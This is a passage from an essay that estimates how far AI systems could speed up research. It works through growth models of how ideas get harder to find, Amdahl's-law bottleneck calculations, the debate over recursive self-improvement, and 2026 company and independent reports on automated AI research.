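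A more modest way to estimate the effect of AI researchers starts from how research has worked so far. Economists who study ideas often assume that the growth rate of technology depends on research effort and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

*g* = *θE*/*A*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *E* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For *g* to stay constant, effort has to grow β times as fast as technology, so in the long run the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by β.

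*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that research effort in the American economy has to grow about three times as fast as productivity. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or a little over 4% a year, but productivity growth had not risen. At a ratio of three to one, 4% annual growth in research effort produces productivity growth of 1.3% a year. If AI systems allowed research effort to grow by 30% a year, productivity would grow by 10% a year at the same ratio, a rate of growth the world economy has never come close to sustaining.

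Growth would take about six years to rise from 1.3% to 5%, and about fourteen to reach 9%, even if the whole research effort immediately began growing by 30%. In practice, AI researchers would first have to become numerous and good enough to make up much of that effort.

Growth could be higher still if AI researchers might discover how to make better AI researchers. Suppose their ability improves at the same rate as technology in general, *g*. Research effort then grows by 30% plus *g*, and with a difficulty factor of 3, *g* = (30% + *g*)/3, which gives growth of 15%. With a factor of 1.5, growth would be 60%. With a factor of 1 or below, there is no steady growth rate. Growth keeps accelerating because each improvement in the researchers at least makes up for the added difficulty of the next discovery.

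The result depends on which factor applies to AI. Bloom and colleagues found that it varies widely between fields. Sustaining the regular doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Density grew by about 35% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a factor of only 0.2. If progress in AI is as responsive to research as progress in chips, a feedback loop within the field could accelerate. If it resembles the economy as a whole, the loop would raise growth a good deal and then level off.

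The chip figure probably overstates the case for acceleration. It tracks one feature of a product, and engineers can often improve a single feature much faster than the product's overall value. Chip researchers also relied on ever more expensive factories, which a count of researchers leaves out.

### The part that stays slow

Most work consists of several tasks, and speeding up some of them doesn't shorten the others. Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, and AI does 36 hours of that work (90%) ten times faster. The project now takes 3.6 hours of AI work and four hours of human work, or 7.6 hours in all, so the researcher finishes projects 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the four human hours would remain, so the researcher could finish projects at most ten times as fast.

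| Share of the work AI does | That part ten times faster | That part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law. It implies that once AI is reasonably fast, extending the range of tasks it can do matters more than making it faster. It also helps explain why computing improved rapidly for decades but added little to growth, since calculation was only a small part of the economy's work.

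Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could repeatedly redesign itself until it far exceeded human ability. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers recursive self-improvement a central point of disagreement and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They reply on AI as Normal Technology that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology itself. A better design cannot shorten a clinical trial, replace the air traffic control system or provide experience of driving on real roads. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

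Their reply is strong for medicine and transport, where the slow tasks involve patients, regulators and physical equipment. It is weaker for AI research, where much of the work is writing code and running experiments on computers the developers already own, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. The main outside limit is computing capacity. An AI system that designs experiments ten times faster still has to wait for chips to run them, unless it also finds ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

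The bottleneck calculation also assumes that the work is still done in the same way. Just as factories eventually removed their shafts, laboratories might drop some of the slow steps, for instance by replacing some physical tests with simulations or running many cheap experiments instead of a single expensive one. This would raise the upper limit, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

### AI research in 2026

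AI companies are the natural place to look for early signs of a feedback loop, because they have the best models and the strongest reasons to use them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

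Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The bottleneck calculation shows that these results are compatible. If AI had made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to remove at least half of the work. The figure for code is even easier to misread. If staff spent a quarter of their time writing code and AI made 80% of that instantaneous, they would save a fifth of their time and work 1.25 times as fast.

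These are upper limits on the gains from the measured shares alone, because people also need time to write instructions and check results. They leave out possible gains from projects that companies would try only because AI labour is cheap. A share that rises from under 1% to 26% in six months could also pass half fairly soon, and the absence of a doubling so far is only moderate evidence against one in 2027.

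OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims a comparable milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a few days under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

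Both companies are reporting on their own products and benefit when investors believe that progress is about to speed up. There is much less independent evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, but they suggest that, by mid-2026, the slow part of AI research had moved from writing code to deciding what was worth finding out and judging whether the answer was any good.
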